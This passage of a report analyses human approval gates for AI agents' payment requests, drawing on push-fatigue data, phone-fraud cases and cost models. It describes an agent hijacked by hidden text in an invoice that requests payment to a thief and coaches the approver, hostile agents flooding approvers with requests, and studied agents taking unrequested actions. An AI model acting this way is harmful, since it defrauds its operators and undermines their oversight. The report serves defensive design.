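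Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes a breach in September 2022. The attacker had a contractor's password, which Uber thinks the attacker probably bought on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. This kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted a request.

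The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions in tools including G-Suite and Slack. The attacker posted a message to the whole company and changed a setting so that some internal websites showed staff a graphic image. Uber believed the attacker had also downloaded internal Slack messages and information from its finance team's invoice management tool. It had found no sign that the attacker reached the systems behind its apps or the databases that hold card numbers and trip histories, although its investigation was still under way.

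To contain the breach, Uber disabled many internal tools, replaced the keys to internal services and blocked changes to its code. It required employees to log in again as it restored the tools, and said it was strengthening its login policies.

The case shows that repeated attempts can end in an approval, but Uber does not say how many prompts the contractor received or why they accepted the last one. The cause could have been annoyance, a slip or confusion.

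The approval was damaging because it opened a login session, which the attacker could use to look for other ways in. If the gate limits each approval to one action, a head of finance who gives in to a flood of payment requests releases only one payment. That could still be expensive, but it would not let the attacker into other accounts.

### What Duo's records show

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, analysed 15,000 push attacks between June 2023 and May 2024 on users of Duo, Cisco's login product. Users accepted 5% of the fraudulent prompts and ignored or reported most of the others.

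The 5% appears to be the share of prompts that users accepted, although Talos's phrase "sent push attacks" could also refer to whole attacks. Talos does not report the share of victims who accepted at least one prompt, which a company would need to estimate how likely an attack on one of its employees is to succeed.

Most of the people who accepted a prompt had received between one and five, and a very small number had received 20 to 50. These counts don't establish whether attackers succeed mainly through habit or confusion rather than by bombarding people with prompts. If attackers rarely send more than five, most people who accept will have received five or fewer, whatever their reasons for accepting. Comparing them with the people who never accepted would help to settle the question.

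Attackers sent most fraudulent prompts between 10:00 and 16:00 UTC. In the United States, the largest peak came between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people log in for the day and expect a prompt. Talos presumes that attackers choose these hours so that the prompts look like part of an ordinary working day.

In a single attack, most login attempts came within 60 seconds of each other. Duo's prompts expire after 60 seconds, and attempts most often failed because nobody responded. Talos infers that attackers send a few prompts to one person, then move on to the next, to reach as many people as possible during the morning peak.

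Talos also reports that accepted fraudulent prompts were the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents its response team handled in the first quarter of 2024. This is a share of incidents serious enough for an organisation to seek help, so it can't be compared with the 5%. Even if people rarely accept fraudulent prompts, enough attempts can produce many breaches.

The records include only attacks that Duo identified, so they may miss cases where a user accepted a prompt and nobody later recognised the login as fraudulent. The true acceptance rate could therefore be higher than 5%.

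### The chance of one approval among many

An attacker needs only one yes. If a person approves each fraudulent prompt with probability *p*, and her decisions are independent of each other, the chance that she approves at least one of *n* prompts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. On these assumptions, an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time with one prompt succeeds about 40% of the time with ten.

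Real decisions are not independent, because the same person answers every prompt, and some people check everything while others check almost nothing. The table shows three invented groups that each approve an average of 5% of first prompts. The chance of at least one approval grows with more prompts, but at very different rates in the three groups.

| Prompts sent to each person | Everyone approves 5% of prompts | One person in ten approves half, and the rest approve none | One person in twenty approves all, and the rest approve none |
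|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% | 5% |

In the last column, sending more prompts doesn't help the attacker, because anyone who would approve has already done so. Duo's 5% is compatible with any of these patterns, so a company can't use it to judge how dangerous a flood of prompts would be.

A person's likelihood of approving a prompt can also change during an attack. She may become suspicious after the third prompt and call the security team, which makes her less likely to approve any later one. Or she may get tired and approve one to get back to sleep, so an approval rate based mostly on short attacks would underestimate the danger of long ones. If her phone is in another room, she will miss ten prompts in a row, and the attacker has no better chance than with one.

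The formula is more realistic when an attacker sends one prompt to each of ten people, because their decisions are more independent. Moving from person to person, as Talos thinks Duo's attackers do, may therefore work better than sending many prompts to one person. An agent's payment requests usually go to one or two people authorized to approve them, so a hostile agent has fewer people to try.

### Number matching

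Number matching requires the person to type into their phone a number shown on the screen where the request began. If an attacker tries to log in as the head of finance, the number appears on the attacker's screen. The head of finance can't see it, so she can't approve the login by accident or just to stop the prompts. Sending more prompts doesn't help the attacker, because each one has a new number.

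CISA recommends number matching for organisations that use push prompts and can't yet adopt a phishing-resistant method. It considers number matching one of the best interim measures, but weaker than phishing-resistant login. A fake login page can still relay the number to the victim.

NIST requires a person to transfer a code between channels, which also rules out the compare-and-approve design that Jubur and colleagues tested. NIST used to accept that design but stopped because it made people more likely to approve without comparing.

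Letting the user pick a number from a short list does not satisfy NIST either, because she may guess. If she taps one of three numbers at random, she has a one-in-three chance of approving the attacker's login. Over three prompts, the chance of at least one correct guess rises to 70%. NIST requires the secret to have at least six digits, which makes a lucky guess very unlikely. The four-digit codes that Talos mentions as a countermeasure in Duo would be too short.

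The case for number matching rests mainly on how it works. CISA's fact sheet contains no measurements of its effect, and Talos recommends it without comparing acceptance rates with and without it. Still, there is strong reason to expect it to stop accidental taps and approvals given out of annoyance, because people can't enter a number they have never seen.

### Agents and the missing screen

Number matching is a poor fit for many agent requests. This conclusion follows from how the method works, not from an experiment.

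When the invoice agent's request reaches the head of finance on the train, no screen in front of her shows a number. Having the agent send her the number in a chat message would remove the protection. Number matching stops an outsider who sees the number but has no easy way to give it to the victim, whereas the agent can message her directly. If hidden text in an invoice has taken over the agent, it can request a payment to a thief, receive the number and ask her to type it in, so a correct answer shows only that she read the agent's message.

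The gate could instead show the number on its own website, which she would open on a laptop that the agent cannot control. Having to visit the website first would prevent accidental taps, but she could still copy the number without reading the payment details. She would also need a second device, which defeats much of the purpose of approving by phone.

For payments, it may be more useful to ask the approver for something she can find only by checking, so that she can't approve from habit. The approval screen could hide the last four digits of the account number and ask her to type them from the company's supplier record. If the agent has requested payment to a different account, the digits will almost certainly not match, and the system will block the payment.

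This idea is untested and has obvious drawbacks. She needs access to the supplier record, she will sometimes mistype, and repeating the step for every routine invoice would be tiresome. Hiding digits also removes information from the screen, so the gate should show the full number before her final confirmation. The step might be worthwhile for a first payment to a new account, as long as she doesn't take the digits from an invoice the agent supplied.

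Number matching is more practical when someone is working alongside an agent, such as a developer at a laptop. The gate would have to show the number in a window that the agent can't read or write to. If the number appeared in the agent's terminal, the agent could again attach a false explanation to it.

### Limiting the number of prompts

An agent can raise requests faster than anyone can read them, so the gate should limit how many reach the approver. NIST recommends, but does not require, that a login service set a reasonable limit on the rate or total number of push notifications it sends after the last successful login.

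Developers can't assume that their software already limits the number of pending approvals. Kodathala and colleagues found that a single turn by a language model could create 20 pending approvals in five of the agent runtimes they tested. They were able to open 50 in Microsoft's approval design, which leaves limits to the surrounding system.

The researchers' own gate, ASU, has five limits. The last column of the table is inferred from how each limit works, because they did not measure the limits' drawbacks.

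| Default limit in ASU | What it restrains | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pending request per session | A stack of prompts from one agent | A genuine invoice waits behind a junk request |
| Identical retries merged into one | A faulty agent that repeats itself | Little, although a hostile agent can avoid it by changing the amount by a cent |
| Six calls a minute per session | A sudden burst of requests | Legitimate work slows down when it needs many calls |
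| Three pending requests per approver, across all sessions | Several sessions that target one person | Three junk requests can keep out every other agent |
| A lockout after three refusals | An agent that keeps asking until it gets a yes | The agent's genuine work stops too |

Kodathala and colleagues tested flooding their simulated approver, which sometimes misses wrong details, with approval prompts. Without limits on prompts, flooding succeeded every time. With limits, it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials against every design that bound the approval to an action. Each result comes from only 20 trials, so the uncertainty is large. For the default settings, the 95% confidence interval is 39% to 78%. Flooding succeeded slightly more often against designs that used one-time codes (65% and 70%), because relaying the code gave the attacker an additional prompt.

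Limits are only a partial defense because they reduce *n*, the number of chances, but not *p*, the probability of a mistake. If an approver misses a wrong detail 20% of the time and a lockout follows three refusals, a hostile agent has a 49% chance of success (1 − 0.8³). If *p* is 0.05, the chance falls to 14%. A company that sets a lockout therefore also needs a screen that makes wrong details easy to see.

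The researchers assumed the miss rates, so these percentages don't predict how often a flood of requests would fool real staff. Their more dependable finding is that limiting an attacker to a few attempts does not make a successful attack unlikely if the approver often makes mistakes.

A flood of requests can also do harm even if no one approves any of them. If the head of finance's queue is full of junk, the 4,800-euro payment may miss its due date, and a request to block a compromised account could be delayed. That might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the company. The gate could limit the damage by giving each agent its own allowance, so that one agent can't fill the whole queue, and by reserving a place for urgent safety actions.

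The lockout should apply to the agent, not the approver. Locking the head of finance out of the approval app would let a hostile agent block every payment she is responsible for. The gate should also keep counting refusals when the agent cancels a request and submits a new one. NIST has a similar rule for logins, where issuing a new code must not reset the count of failed attempts.

Unanswered prompts are harder to interpret, because people miss genuine requests too. If the gate counted every unanswered prompt as a refusal, an approver who spent the afternoon in meetings could lock out an agent that was working properly. It would be safer to stop sending new prompts after a few go unanswered and keep the requests in a list for the approver to open later.

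An explicit refusal deserves more attention. CISA advises companies to investigate denied login prompts because a prompt appears only after someone has entered the correct password, and that person may be an attacker. A refused agent request can also be a sign that the agent has misread an invoice or that hidden text has changed its instructions. After three refusals, someone should check what the agent has been reading before it sends the head of finance another request.

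## How approvers are deceived

A head of finance can read and understand every word on the approval screen and still approve a fraud because somebody has given her a false reason to say yes. Here, "social engineering" refers only to this kind of deception, although security specialists use the term for almost any manipulation of people.

Deceived approvers have read the prompt. They can name the amount, the payee and the reason for the payment, but the reason is false, so sending fewer prompts won't help them much. Push fatigue is a different failure, in which approvers are worn down by prompts and may not be able to say afterwards what they approved.

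### Phone calls that explain the prompt

An unexpected login prompt looks suspicious because the user can't think of a reason for it, but an attacker can call and give her one. The caller claims to be from IT support, says the company is moving everyone to a new login method, and tells her to expect a request on her phone. When the request arrives, it comes from the real service, in the real app, at the moment the caller predicted, so it seems to confirm the story.

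In *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026), Okta, which sells login services, describes how callers use software to change a fake login page while the victim is looking at it, so that the page matches the conversation and the genuine prompt. Number matching doesn't help, because the caller can tell the victim which number to enter.

*Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes an extortion campaign that began in early 2026 and targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the UK. The group's hired callers often rang employees on their personal mobiles, away from the company's usual support channels, and told them about a new login method. Employees gave a code or approved a prompt, believing they were completing a setup step. The story also gave them an innocent explanation for any security alerts that followed. In one case, the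 group downloaded more than a million files.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued an alert about a similar campaign on 28 October 2026. According to NetNewsLedger's *Canadian cyber agency warns of active help desk voice phishing campaign* (2026), the callers had increasingly focused on financial and legal organisations since July. They sometimes made the help desk's real number appear on the victim's phone, and they mentioned missed deadlines or real colleagues.

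The Dutch police have reconstructed one such call, part of the theft in early 2026 of data on more than six million customers of Odido, a telecoms company. A man rang customer service, posed as a colleague from IT and used so much internal terminology that the employee believed him (rotterdam.nieuws.nl, *Politie deelt stem van verdachte in onderzoek naar hack Odido*, 2026). The employee typed a password and a verification code into a copy of Odido's login page. The caller then said the problem was solved, and the two thanked each other and hung up. The employee typed a code instead of tapping a prompt, so the case is better evidence of how callers persuade people than of how push approval fails.

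Some callers succeed without inside knowledge. Cisco Talos investigated several attacks in the third quarter of 2026 in which fake IT staff talked employees into opening remote access sessions. A Talos researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026) found no clear evidence that the attackers knew more about their victims than names and contact details. The victims held a range of positions, so a company that trains only its executives and administrators would miss many of the people attackers call.

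Voice phishing was the entry point in 11% of the 2025 break-ins where Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, could identify one, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Only software exploits were more common, at 32%. These figures leave out failed calls, so they don't show how often a call succeeds.

Large technology companies have fallen for such calls too. In July 2025, Cisco learned that a caller had deceived one of its representatives and exported basic profile information from a customer database (Cisco, 2025). *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) lists Google, Charter and RingCentral among the other victims. Whittaker writes that the top voice-phishing hackers don't use AI, although it may make such attacks easier for beginners.

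Okta and Google both recommend phishing-resistant login, such as passkeys, but phone scammers have begun to work around it. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* reports that one group is likely tricking users into approving the registration of an attacker's passkey. An approval gate should therefore treat adding a device as a high-risk action and describe it in plain words, such as "Let a new phone approve payments in your name".

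Specific wording in an approval request should generally make it harder for a caller to deceive the approver. Almost any story about IT support can explain "Approve sign-in?", but "Pay 4,800 euros to this account" requires a reason why the company owes somebody 4,800 euros, which a forged invoice provides.

### BankID and the same-place test

BankID is a Swedish app for identifying oneself online and authorising payments. It has more than 8.5 million users, according to *Payments Report 2025* from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank.

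Phone fraudsters exploited BankID requests that could begin on one device and end on another. BankID's *Secure start will be mandatory from 1 May 2024* (2022) describes how a fraudster would open an online service, enter the victim's personal identity number, then call and persuade the victim to use BankID. The victim's approval let the fraudster into the service.

BankID's response was secure start, which checks that the person using the service is also the person answering the request on the phone. Every organisation that uses BankID had until 1 May 2024 to adopt it. BankID slides from Finance Sweden, the banks' trade association, show two versions. If the service and the app are on the same device, the service opens the app automatically. If they are on different devices, the user has to show that both are in the same place, typically by scanning a QR code on the screen.

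A QR code protects better than number matching against a fraudster who phones the victim, because a caller can't read it out as he could a number. An animated code also changes too quickly for a copied image to be much use. The fraudster could still persuade the victim to log in and send the money herself, since her phone and the screen showing the code would then be in the same place, as the test requires.

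It is unclear how much fraud secure start prevented. When BankID announced the deadline, it reported that most BankID fraud took place on services without secure start. But if those services handled, say, 80% of logins, they would have had most of the fraud even if secure start did nothing. The announcement also came two years before the deadline, so it doesn't cover fraud after the deadline.

Even a clear fall in fraud after May 2024 would be hard to interpret. Services could adopt secure start early, and BankID's *Support for static QR ends* (2025) shows that older, static QR codes still worked until the end of April 2025. The banks also presented their own measures in May 2024, which according to the Riksbank included transaction monitoring, payment delays, limits on amounts and ways to exclude fraudsters from BankID. The case for secure start therefore rests on how it works rather than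 on a measured effect.

### India's ban on requests between individuals

UPI, India's instant payment system, had a "collect request" feature that was closer to an agent's payment request. One person could ask another for money through the app, and the money left the second person's account once they approved the request and entered a PIN.

People used UPI's payment requests to remind friends about debts, but Business Today's *NPCI to tighten UPI rules* (2025) explains that fraudsters used them to trick people into approving payments they never intended to make. The PIN was evidence that the right person had approved the payment, but it didn't prevent the fraud because that person was the one being deceived.

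The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, first limited the amount of each collect request. Eastern Mirror reports that fraud through these requests was common in UPI's early days and fell dramatically after a cap of about 2,000 rupees per request. It gives no figures, so we don't know how large the fall was or how much of it was due to the cap. The corporation then ended collect requests between individuals altogether. Its circular of 29 July 2025, quoted in The Week's *NPCI to stop UPI P2P 'collect requests' from Oct 1* (2025), ordered banks and payment apps to stop processing them by 1 October.

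If the cap had already removed most of this fraud, the ban can have had only a small further effect, and total UPI fraud would be a poor measure of it. The ban is more useful as evidence of the operator's judgement. After years of running a very large payment system, the operator decided that letting strangers send people payment prompts was not worth the risk, even for small sums.

A company would lose most of the benefit of its agent if it banned all payment requests, but it can ban some kinds. For example, the gate could reject any payment to an account that a person hasn't already added to the supplier records.

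### When "did I start this?" stops working

Users are often told to refuse any prompt they didn't start. Secure start enforces a version of this rule, and under India's ban, individuals can pay each other only if the payer starts the payment.

The rule doesn't help the head of finance. She didn't start the request for the packaging payment, but she didn't start any of the agent's genuine requests either. If she refused every request she didn't start, the agent could pay nobody. Months of approving the genuine ones may also teach her to ignore the one warning sign that people learn to look for in login prompts.

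Checking that a request is authentic does little to protect the approver, because a fraudulent payment request can come from the company's own agent, through the company's own approval gate. A fraudster may only have to send an invoice to the address the agent reads, without the approver's password or a convincing phone voice. The agent then puts the fraudster's account number into a request that the approver has good reason to trust.

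The approver has to ask about the payment instead: whether the company ordered these goods, and how it knows that the account belongs to the supplier. Order and delivery records can show whether it ordered the goods, but they can't verify the account, which is the detail a fraudster most needs to change.

### An accurate screen and a forged invoice

Suppose the supplier has delivered the packaging, and the company owes it 4,800 euros. A fraudster finds out and emails an invoice that looks like the supplier's usual one but has a different account number.

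1. The agent reads the invoice correctly. It contains no hidden instructions, so a filter for prompt injection has nothing to find.
2. The agent requests a payment of 4,800 euros to the account on the invoice.
3. The gate generates an accurate approval screen from that request.
4. The head of finance checks the order, the delivery and the amount, and all three are right. She compares the account number with the invoice digit by digit, and it matches.
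5. She approves with her passkey, and the gate pays exactly what she approved.

A payment can still go to a thief even when the approval covers one exact action, the agent couldn't have supplied the approval itself, and the right person checked the request before approving it. If the company keeps signed approvals, the record will correctly show that the approver agreed to pay the thief's account, which could count against her in a dispute.

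Her careful comparison gave her no information about whether the invoice was forged. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes this precise:

odds of forgery after a match = odds before × P(match | forged) / P(match | genuine).

The agent copied the account number from the invoice, so the two match whether the invoice is genuine or forged. A match therefore doesn't change the odds of forgery. If one invoice in 500 is forged, the chance that this one is forged is still one in 500 after the approver has checked every digit.

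A useful check has to be more likely to fail when the invoice is forged. That requires information the fraudster didn't supply.

### Showing where the account number came from

The gate can show the approver the source of each important detail. For the forged invoice, part of the screen might look like this:

```
Pay         4,800.00 EUR to Packaging supplier
Account     [number on the invoice]
Source      PDF attached to an email received today
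On record   [a different number], paid 14 times
```

The last two lines show her that the account number came from an outsider and conflicts with the company's existing records. The gate should get this information by searching the original email and the supplier records itself, instead of relying on the agent.

Provenance (where a piece of information came from) can also mislead. The words "from the supplier's invoice" may reassure an approver, but they only mean that somebody sent a document. The sender's address is also weak evidence, because an invoice from the supplier's real mailbox could come from someone who has broken into it. The extortion group that Larsen and colleagues tracked has sent demands from hijacked company email accounts since at least March 2026.

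None of the trials discussed so far has tested whether provenance labels improve people's decisions. In the experiment by Jubur and colleagues, participants often ignored codes that plainly didn't match, which gives some reason to doubt that labels would help. A gate that acts on a conflict would be safer than one that only displays it.

### Flagging new accounts

The simplest action is to stop any payment to an account the company hasn't paid before until somebody has checked it. Suppose that out of 1,000 invoices, two are forged and both give a new account. Another 30 are genuine but give a new account because the supplier is new or has changed banks. The company would then check 32 invoices, including both forgeries.

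| | Invoices | Forged | Chance that one is forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All invoices | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Flagged as a new account | 32 | 2 | 6.3% |
| Not flagged | 968 | 0 | 0% |

The company now has to investigate 32 invoices instead of 1,000, and each flagged invoice is about 30 times as likely to be forged as an average one. But 30 of the 32 flags are false alarms. If the flag is only a yellow label above the usual approve button, the head of finance will soon learn that it nearly always means a supplier has changed banks.

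The zero in the last row depends on the supplier records being correct. If the fraudster first gets somebody to update the supplier's bank details, the forged invoice will match the record and raise no flag. Changing those details therefore needs at least as much protection as making a payment, and an emailed request should not be enough for the agent to change them.

Some banks also check whether the payee's name matches the name on the account. This catches a careless fraudster, but an account opened under a similar company name might pass.

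Following the example of the Indian cap, the gate could also allow only a small first payment to a new account and hold the rest until the supplier confirms that the money arrived. The confirmation has to come from someone the company already knows, because otherwise the fraudster could provide it.

### Calling a known contact

The head of finance can call the supplier on a number the company had before the invoice arrived. The Canadian alert gives employees the same advice for unexpected IT calls, and NetNewsLedger adds that neither caller ID nor a familiar logo proves a request is genuine.

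The call verifies nothing if the fraudster supplied the number. In one of the Talos cases that Help Net Security reports, the victim dialled a fake IT support number from a browser pop-up and later gave the attacker remote access. An approver could easily make the same mistake by asking an agent for the supplier's phone number, because the agent might well take one from the latest invoice. The gate should show the number from the supplier record and the date it was last changed.

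The wording of her question also matters, because a busy clerk may just say yes to "Is your new account the one ending in 4471?" Asking "Which account should we pay?" makes the clerk look it up.

The table applies a flag and a call to different versions of the fraud.

| How the false account arrives | New-account flag | Call to the number on record |
|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice from an outside address | Raises it | Exposes the fraud |
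| Forged invoice from the supplier's own mailbox | Raises it | Exposes the fraud, although an email would go to the fraudster |
| Invoice from an invented supplier | Raises it, as for any new supplier | Impossible, because there is no earlier number |
| Supplier record changed beforehand | Doesn't raise it | Never happens, because nothing prompts it |
| Dishonest employee at the supplier | Raises it | Fails if that employee answers |

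The official advice to call back is sensible, but it doesn't include measurements of how much fraud this prevents or how often busy staff skip the call.

According to Okta, some banks and cryptocurrency exchanges are trying a different check. A customer who receives a call can open the company's app to see whether the caller is one of its representatives. A company could add this check to its approval app for calls from its own IT staff, but it wouldn't help with calls from suppliers unless they ran a similar service.

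### Delaying the payment

A delay gives people time to discover a fraud before the money leaves. Swedish banks included delays in their 2024 measures. Finance Sweden says in a fact sheet that customers had asked for delays and extra limits on amounts to protect their accounts. It also warns that customers may need to plan further ahead for some services.

The breach at Odido shows why preventing an action can matter more than reacting quickly. Security.NL's *Odido* reports that the company blocked the compromised account within an hour, but the attackers had already downloaded the customer data. Odido and a security company then investigated and concluded that nobody had stolen any data. They learned otherwise when the attackers claimed the theft.

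A delay prevents fraud only if someone discovers the fraud before the delay ends. With a forged invoice, the first person to notice may be the real supplier, who complains when the payment is several weeks late. In that case, holding the payment overnight would achieve nothing by itself. The gate has to use the delay to check the payment, for instance by telling the supplier's known contact that the payment is about to go to a new account and asking whether they object.

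The notice must also reach someone. The Canadian alert warns that attackers delete security notices after they get into an account, so they may delete an email to the head of finance or the supplier before anyone reads it. A text message or phone call is harder to remove. Because a notice may go unseen, a lack of reply should not count as consent for a large payment.

Delays suit invoices better than emergencies, because a payment due in ten days can usually wait for two.

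### Giving the second approver a different job

A second approver adds little by checking a request against the same forged invoice, because neither comparison can reveal the fraud.

The financial controller can add more protection by doing a different check from the head of finance. The head of finance could confirm that the company owes the money, while the controller phones the supplier for the account number without first seeing the invoice. She then types the number into the gate, which releases the payment only if the number matches the one in the agent's request. A fraudster would have to deceive both people about different things, and the controller would be using a phone number that the fraudster didn't choose.

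The risk also depends on whether the company requires both approvals or accepts either. If any one of five managers can approve a new account, a caller can try all five and needs to deceive only one. In one attack that Talos investigated, the attacker sent two waves of phishing messages, probably expecting at least one person to fall for them.

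## Choosing which actions need approval, and what it costs

If phoning a supplier takes ten minutes, the financial controller can check a few new accounts a week, but not every invoice. The company therefore has to choose which of its agents' actions a person should review. The sixth premise is that the dangerous actions trigger an approval request and that the burden on operators stays bearable.

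### Four kinds of burden

Operator burden has four parts: the time the approver spends answering, the interruption to her other work, the delay to the agent's work, and requests that arrive outside working hours.

Suppose the company's agents send the head of finance 40 requests in a day and she spends 20 seconds on each. Answering them takes her about 13 minutes. If each request blocks the agent for 8 minutes before she replies, the total delay to the agents' work is 5 hours 20 minutes. If she also needs two minutes to get back to what she was doing each time, she loses another 80 minutes.

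Interruptions are harder on someone using the agent for her own task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that she has to pursue her goal while also judging each step's accuracy, safety and possible consequences.

The delay matters less if the agent can do something else in the meantime. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can work on other tasks until the system notifies it of the answer. An 8-minute delay does no harm if an invoice is due in ten days. But a coding agent may need the answer before it can take its next step. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that asking about every file change and command prevents users from starting a large task and walking away.

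Agents also work at night. If the 40 requests arrived evenly around the clock, about 27 would fall outside an eight-hour working day. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) found that four of the five harnesses it tested (the software that runs an agent's tools and requests permission) wait for an answer without a time limit. These four don't treat silence as approval or refusal, but a request sent at six in the evening can hold up the work until morning. A company that needs answers sooner has to pay somebody to be on call.

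### What login logs show

University sign-in logs show how long a similar task takes. *How Security-Related Stress and Self-Efficacy Influence Actual Behavior*, by Hastings, Moore and colleagues, analysed 21,071 logins by 109 people at the University of Tulsa, most of them students aged about 20. Each login lasted from the first attempt until it succeeded, failed or had no activity for ten minutes. Logins took 36 seconds on average, and 94% succeeded. This is only a rough guide to payment approvals, which usually involve reading more details but not entering a password.

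Failed logins accounted for more time, with the gaps between a failure and the next attempt adding up to an average of 32 hours per person per month. That figure includes nights, weekends and times when a student had no reason to log in, so most of it is probably not lost work.

The researchers compared the logs with a survey of the same people. Those who felt that security demanded too much of them, or who found its rules unpredictable, stayed away longer after a failure. A 10% higher score on either measure went with nearly 8% more time away. Those who felt that security demanded too much also succeeded slightly less often.

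Confidence had a less simple relationship with performance. People with middling general self-efficacy (belief in their ability to cope with challenges) did best overall. The least confident had a success rate about 8% lower. The most confident succeeded about as often as the middle group but ran into far more errors. Confidence in security tasks specifically was more helpful, and the highest scorers on that measure succeeded about 5% more often than the middle group. Even a self-assured manager may therefore need practice with a company's approval app.

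These links are tentative. People answered the survey about a year before the logs began, and the first round of tests supported only four of the researchers' 21 predictions. The study also can't show whether stress caused the failures.

The largest time saving came from remembered devices, which count as the second factor without any further action. People who relied mainly on one spent about 96% less time per login than those who relied on texted codes, according to the researchers' model. Most ways of reducing an agent's prompts also save time by not asking the person to act, but they remove a check as well.

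### What people do with agents' requests

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds in total, about 8 seconds per action. They blocked 60% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the requested ones.

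Eight seconds is a small burden, but the participants had no other work to interrupt and nothing to wait for. In real use, many people find the prompts annoying enough to turn them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of its coding agent had at some point bypassed permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

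*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, a choice the study attributes to sessions with hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. All the reports describe failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to one.

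The head of finance can't turn off her company's gate, but she can press for a higher payment limit or stop reading the requests.

### Why a careful approver says yes to nearly everything

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same Anthropic article. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate could also be that high because almost all of the requests deserve approval.

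Suppose one request in 2,000 is harmful, and a careful head of finance refuses 90% of harmful requests but also 2% of harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 | 1,999 | 2,000 |
| She refuses, on average | 0.9 | 40 | 41 |
| She approves, on average | 0.1 | 1,959 | 1,959 |

The operator approves 98% of requests, slightly more than Claude Code's users do, and still stops nine out of ten harmful ones. A colleague who never reads the screen would approve 100%, and almost all of the two-point difference comes from harmless requests that the operator refuses by mistake.

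Only about 2% of her refusals (0.9 of 41) concern a harmful action. At 40 requests a day, 2,000 requests take ten working weeks, during which she would hold up about 40 legitimate actions and probably catch one harmful one. Colleagues waiting for their invoices could easily conclude that she is being difficult. If she had the error rates of Yan's participants, who refused 60% of unrequested actions and 6% of requested ones, only 0.5% of her refusals would concern a harmful action.

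Repeated approval is also poor evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that people may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, so software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a request to approve the same action automatically in future.

Turning prompts off isn't always careless, because some experienced users may be watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* says that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development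 but barely exist anywhere else* describes the difference as small.

Planted test requests give much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% figure. Anthropic changed one permission prompt for each of 1,053 paid testers to show a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. However, the testers were working in a practice environment with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing the prompts.

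Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Many of those rejections may only mean that the user preferred a different approach, but they show that users don't approve everything the agent proposes.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A prompt is worth sending when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of asking:

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *d* is the chance that the approver catches it, and *c* is the cost of asking. For example, *p* could be 0.0005 (one in 2,000), *d* 0.9 and *c* 1 euro, the cost of one minute's work by an approver who costs the company 60 euros an hour.

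| Possible loss | Expected saving from a prompt | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 euros | 4.50 euros | Yes |
| 4,800 euros | 2.16 euros | Yes |
| 500 euros | 0.23 euros | No |

The break-even point is *c* / (*p* × *d*), or about 2,200 euros. On these figures, the company's rule of asking about every payment above 1,000 euros is too strict. If *d* were 0.136, the rate among Anthropic's testers, the break-even point would rise to about 14,700 euros, and even the packaging payment would not justify a prompt. It would then be better to improve *d* than to let the payment through unchecked, which wouldn't make it any safer.

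The values also differ from one kind of request to another. In the earlier illustration, two of 32 invoices with a new account were forged, so *p* was 6.3%. Reading the screen can't expose a good forgery, but a call to the supplier might catch 90% of them. If the call costs 10 euros of the controller's time, it is worth making for any such invoice above about 180 euros. The company would do better to have its staff make a few calls than read hundreds of familiar payments.

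The cost of asking includes mistaken refusals as well as the approver's minute. If approvers refuse 2% of harmless requests and each mistake costs 20 euros to sort out, that adds an average of 40 cents per prompt. *c* also includes any cost of delay.

No company knows *p* precisely for its own agents, and *p* can change once an attacker learns which payments go through unchecked. The formula also counts a small chance of ruin only by its average loss. A company that could not survive losing its customer database should therefore require approval before an agent deletes it, even if the formula shows only a slight benefit from asking.

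### How extra prompts weaken the others

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, but each additional prompt may make the approver less attentive to the rest. Suppose the head of finance gets ten requests a day, each with 10,000 euros at stake, and catches 90% of harmful ones. The prompts save 45 euros a day on average and cost 10.

The company then adds 30 requests a day, each with 500 euros at stake, and her catch rate falls to 60%. Her reviews now save only 30 euros a day on the original ten requests and 4.50 on the new ones. Reviewing all 40 costs 40 euros, so the system goes from gaining 35 euros a day to losing 5.50. Most of that change comes from the extra review cost, but the large payments are also less safe.

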